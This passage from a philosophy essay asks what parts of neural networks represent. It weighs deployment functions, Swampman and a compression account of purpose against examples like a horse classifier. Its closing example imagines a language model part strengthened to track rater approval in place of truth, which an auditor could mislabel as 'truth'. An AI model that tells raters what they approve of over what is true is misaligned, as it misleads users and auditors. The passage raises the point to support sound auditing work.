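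Hurshman's reason doesn't apply to every trained part. Dietterich and Bakiri deliberately trained one output to respond to 0, 4, 5, 8 and 9, so they gave it a function, even though they didn't know how its weights would perform it.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, tries to use people's intentions for a whole system to explain the functions of parts that nobody planned. (Etiological functions, such as selected effects, derive from history.) It proposes "deployment functions", on which a system has the function of doing whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. A part has the function of doing whatever it does to contribute to this, whether or not anybody knows about it.

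The abstract's example is ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans couldn't have known about these structures, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea. According to the abstract, forming the structures was therefore the minerals' function.

Suppose a farmer uses our classifier to count horses. The part contributes by responding to horses, so its response to a cow at night is a malfunction, even if no cow at night appeared in training. The farmer's purpose sets a standard for cases that nobody has met yet, which selection on a limited set of pictures can't guarantee. If a neighbour uses the same classifier to detect any large animal loose on the road, the part does its job when it responds to the cow. A researcher can check both claims by finding out what the users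 want and silencing the part on the relevant pictures.

Two things about this account may bother a philosopher. What the part represents can change when somebody finds a new use for it, even if the network stays the same. The account also explains the part's content by appealing to human intentions, which already have content. Petersen wanted to know how a state could be wrong by its own standards, whereas a deployment function makes it wrong only by ours. That is a serious objection to deployment functions as a theory of minds, but it matters much less to someone who wants the farmer's classifier to work.

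Deployment functions don't completely remove the indeterminacy either. The tench detector helps its users both by responding to fingers and by indicating tench. We can know that the users want to find tench without knowing which of these is the feature's own function.

### Swampman and the shortest description

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined particles colliding by chance and forming an exact physical copy of him. This copy, Swampman, would talk and act just like Davidson. But Swampman has no evolutionary or personal history, so on the selected-effect theory his heart has no function, and on standard teleosemantics his thoughts aren't about anything.

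Most people find this hard to believe. Millikan and Neander reply that the intuition is mistaken. Before chemists discovered what water is, people could imagine water that wasn't H2O, but no such thing was possible. Representation could similarly turn out to depend on history, even if we can imagine it without one. Papineau instead argues that teleosemantics is a theory about representation in the actual world, so merely possible creatures are irrelevant to it. Others change the theory of function. Bence Nanay proposes, roughly, that a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness, which can be true of Swampman from his first moment.

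*Teleosemantics & Swampman* notes that we could trace a language model's purposes back to evolution, which produced the people who designed the gradient descent that produced the model. But it says the theory doesn't need to include this chain.

Wentworth's proposal about compression was meant to work without reference to an object's history. In *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, his co-author Ramana Kumar insisted that a heart which formed in a swamp would still pump, and asked what gives such a heart a function. Wentworth answered that we can describe it most briefly as the result of optimising for something. Petersen objected that the laws of physics and the right starting conditions also give a short description of a rock, which has no purpose. Wentworth replied that we should take physics as already known and ask how much an additional objective shortens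 the description.

Suppose our part is a neuron with 64 weights, and listing each weight takes 8 bits, or 512 bits in all. We could instead describe it as the neuron that best picks out horses in a certain set of pictures, and then list how far each actual weight differs from this ideal. If stating the objective takes 100 bits and each correction takes 3, the total is 292 bits. The objective "horses or cows at night" might take 120 bits to state. If the pictures include no cows at night, both objectives lead to the same ideal weights and the same corrections, so the second description takes 312 bits.

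The compression account therefore favours "horse" even where selection favours neither objective, because "horse" is shorter. It can also favour the disjunction. If the researcher's pictures include cows at night, and the neuron's weights fit the disjunction well enough to reduce each correction to 2.5 bits, the description that uses the disjunction takes only 280 bits.

The 20-bit difference depends on having a short name for horses. Wentworth accepted that the length of a description depends on what the person giving it already knows, so people with different background knowledge could assign different purposes. Someone who often needed to talk about horses and cows-at-night as a single category might have one word for it, and "horse" would lose its advantage.

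The account partly allows for malfunction, since a neuron can be a flawed attempt at an ideal, and the corrections describe the flaws. Petersen still doubted that this was enough, because a heart could look like the product of optimisation for pumping without being supposed to pump. The account is also very hard to apply. No general procedure can find the shortest description of a thing, although researchers could compare two descriptions they already have. And a neuron that is useful only together with many others may have no short description of its own, in which case the purpose belongs to the group, as Wentworth held about the pile of driftwood.

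### Predicting, repairing and auditing

A part's plain causal role doesn't depend on its history or anyone's intentions, and researchers can measure it directly. Our part's causal role is just to raise the horse score for horses and for cows at night. As with the crushed kneecap, nothing counts as a malfunction on this account, because it describes only what the part now does.

A researcher can mostly predict what a network will do without settling what its parts represent. If a part responds to horses and also to cows at night, the label "horse or cow at night" predicts its responses better than "horse" does, whichever is its proper content. One reader of the dialogue argued that a researcher doesn't need the one right interpretation of a part, so long as the interpretations together cover what the model does. The training history is still useful because nobody can test every picture. If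 the training data never separated horses from cows at night, a researcher should expect the label "horse" to be unreliable for pictures taken at night, even before finding one that shows it.

Repairing a network requires a standard for deciding which responses to remove. A part's causal role doesn't provide one, and its training history may provide the wrong one, for example if the labels were bad. The natural standard is what the users want the network to do, so deployment functions suit this purpose best. Knowing the training history can then help in choosing a repair, such as adding correctly labeled pictures of cows at night. It can also give a reason not to simply silence the part, since training may have strengthened it for some other job as well.

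*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* argues that interpretability researchers mostly have practical aims, so they care little about a part's history. They want to know how the part contributes to the tasks people now use the model for, even if training stabilised it in a different role. This seems right for repairing a model but wrong for auditing one, where an inspector wants to know whether the model has learned something other than what its users assume.

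Suppose a company deploys a language model to answer questions truthfully, and one of the model's parts is active whenever the answer is true. The part helps the model do what the company wants, so its deployment function is to indicate truth. But if fine-tuning rewarded whatever human raters approved of, it may have strengthened the part for indicating what raters would accept. Truth and rater approval coincide on every question the raters could answer correctly. An auditor who relies on the deployment function will label the part "truth" and may trust it on questions that were too hard for the raters, where training did not favor tracking the truth.
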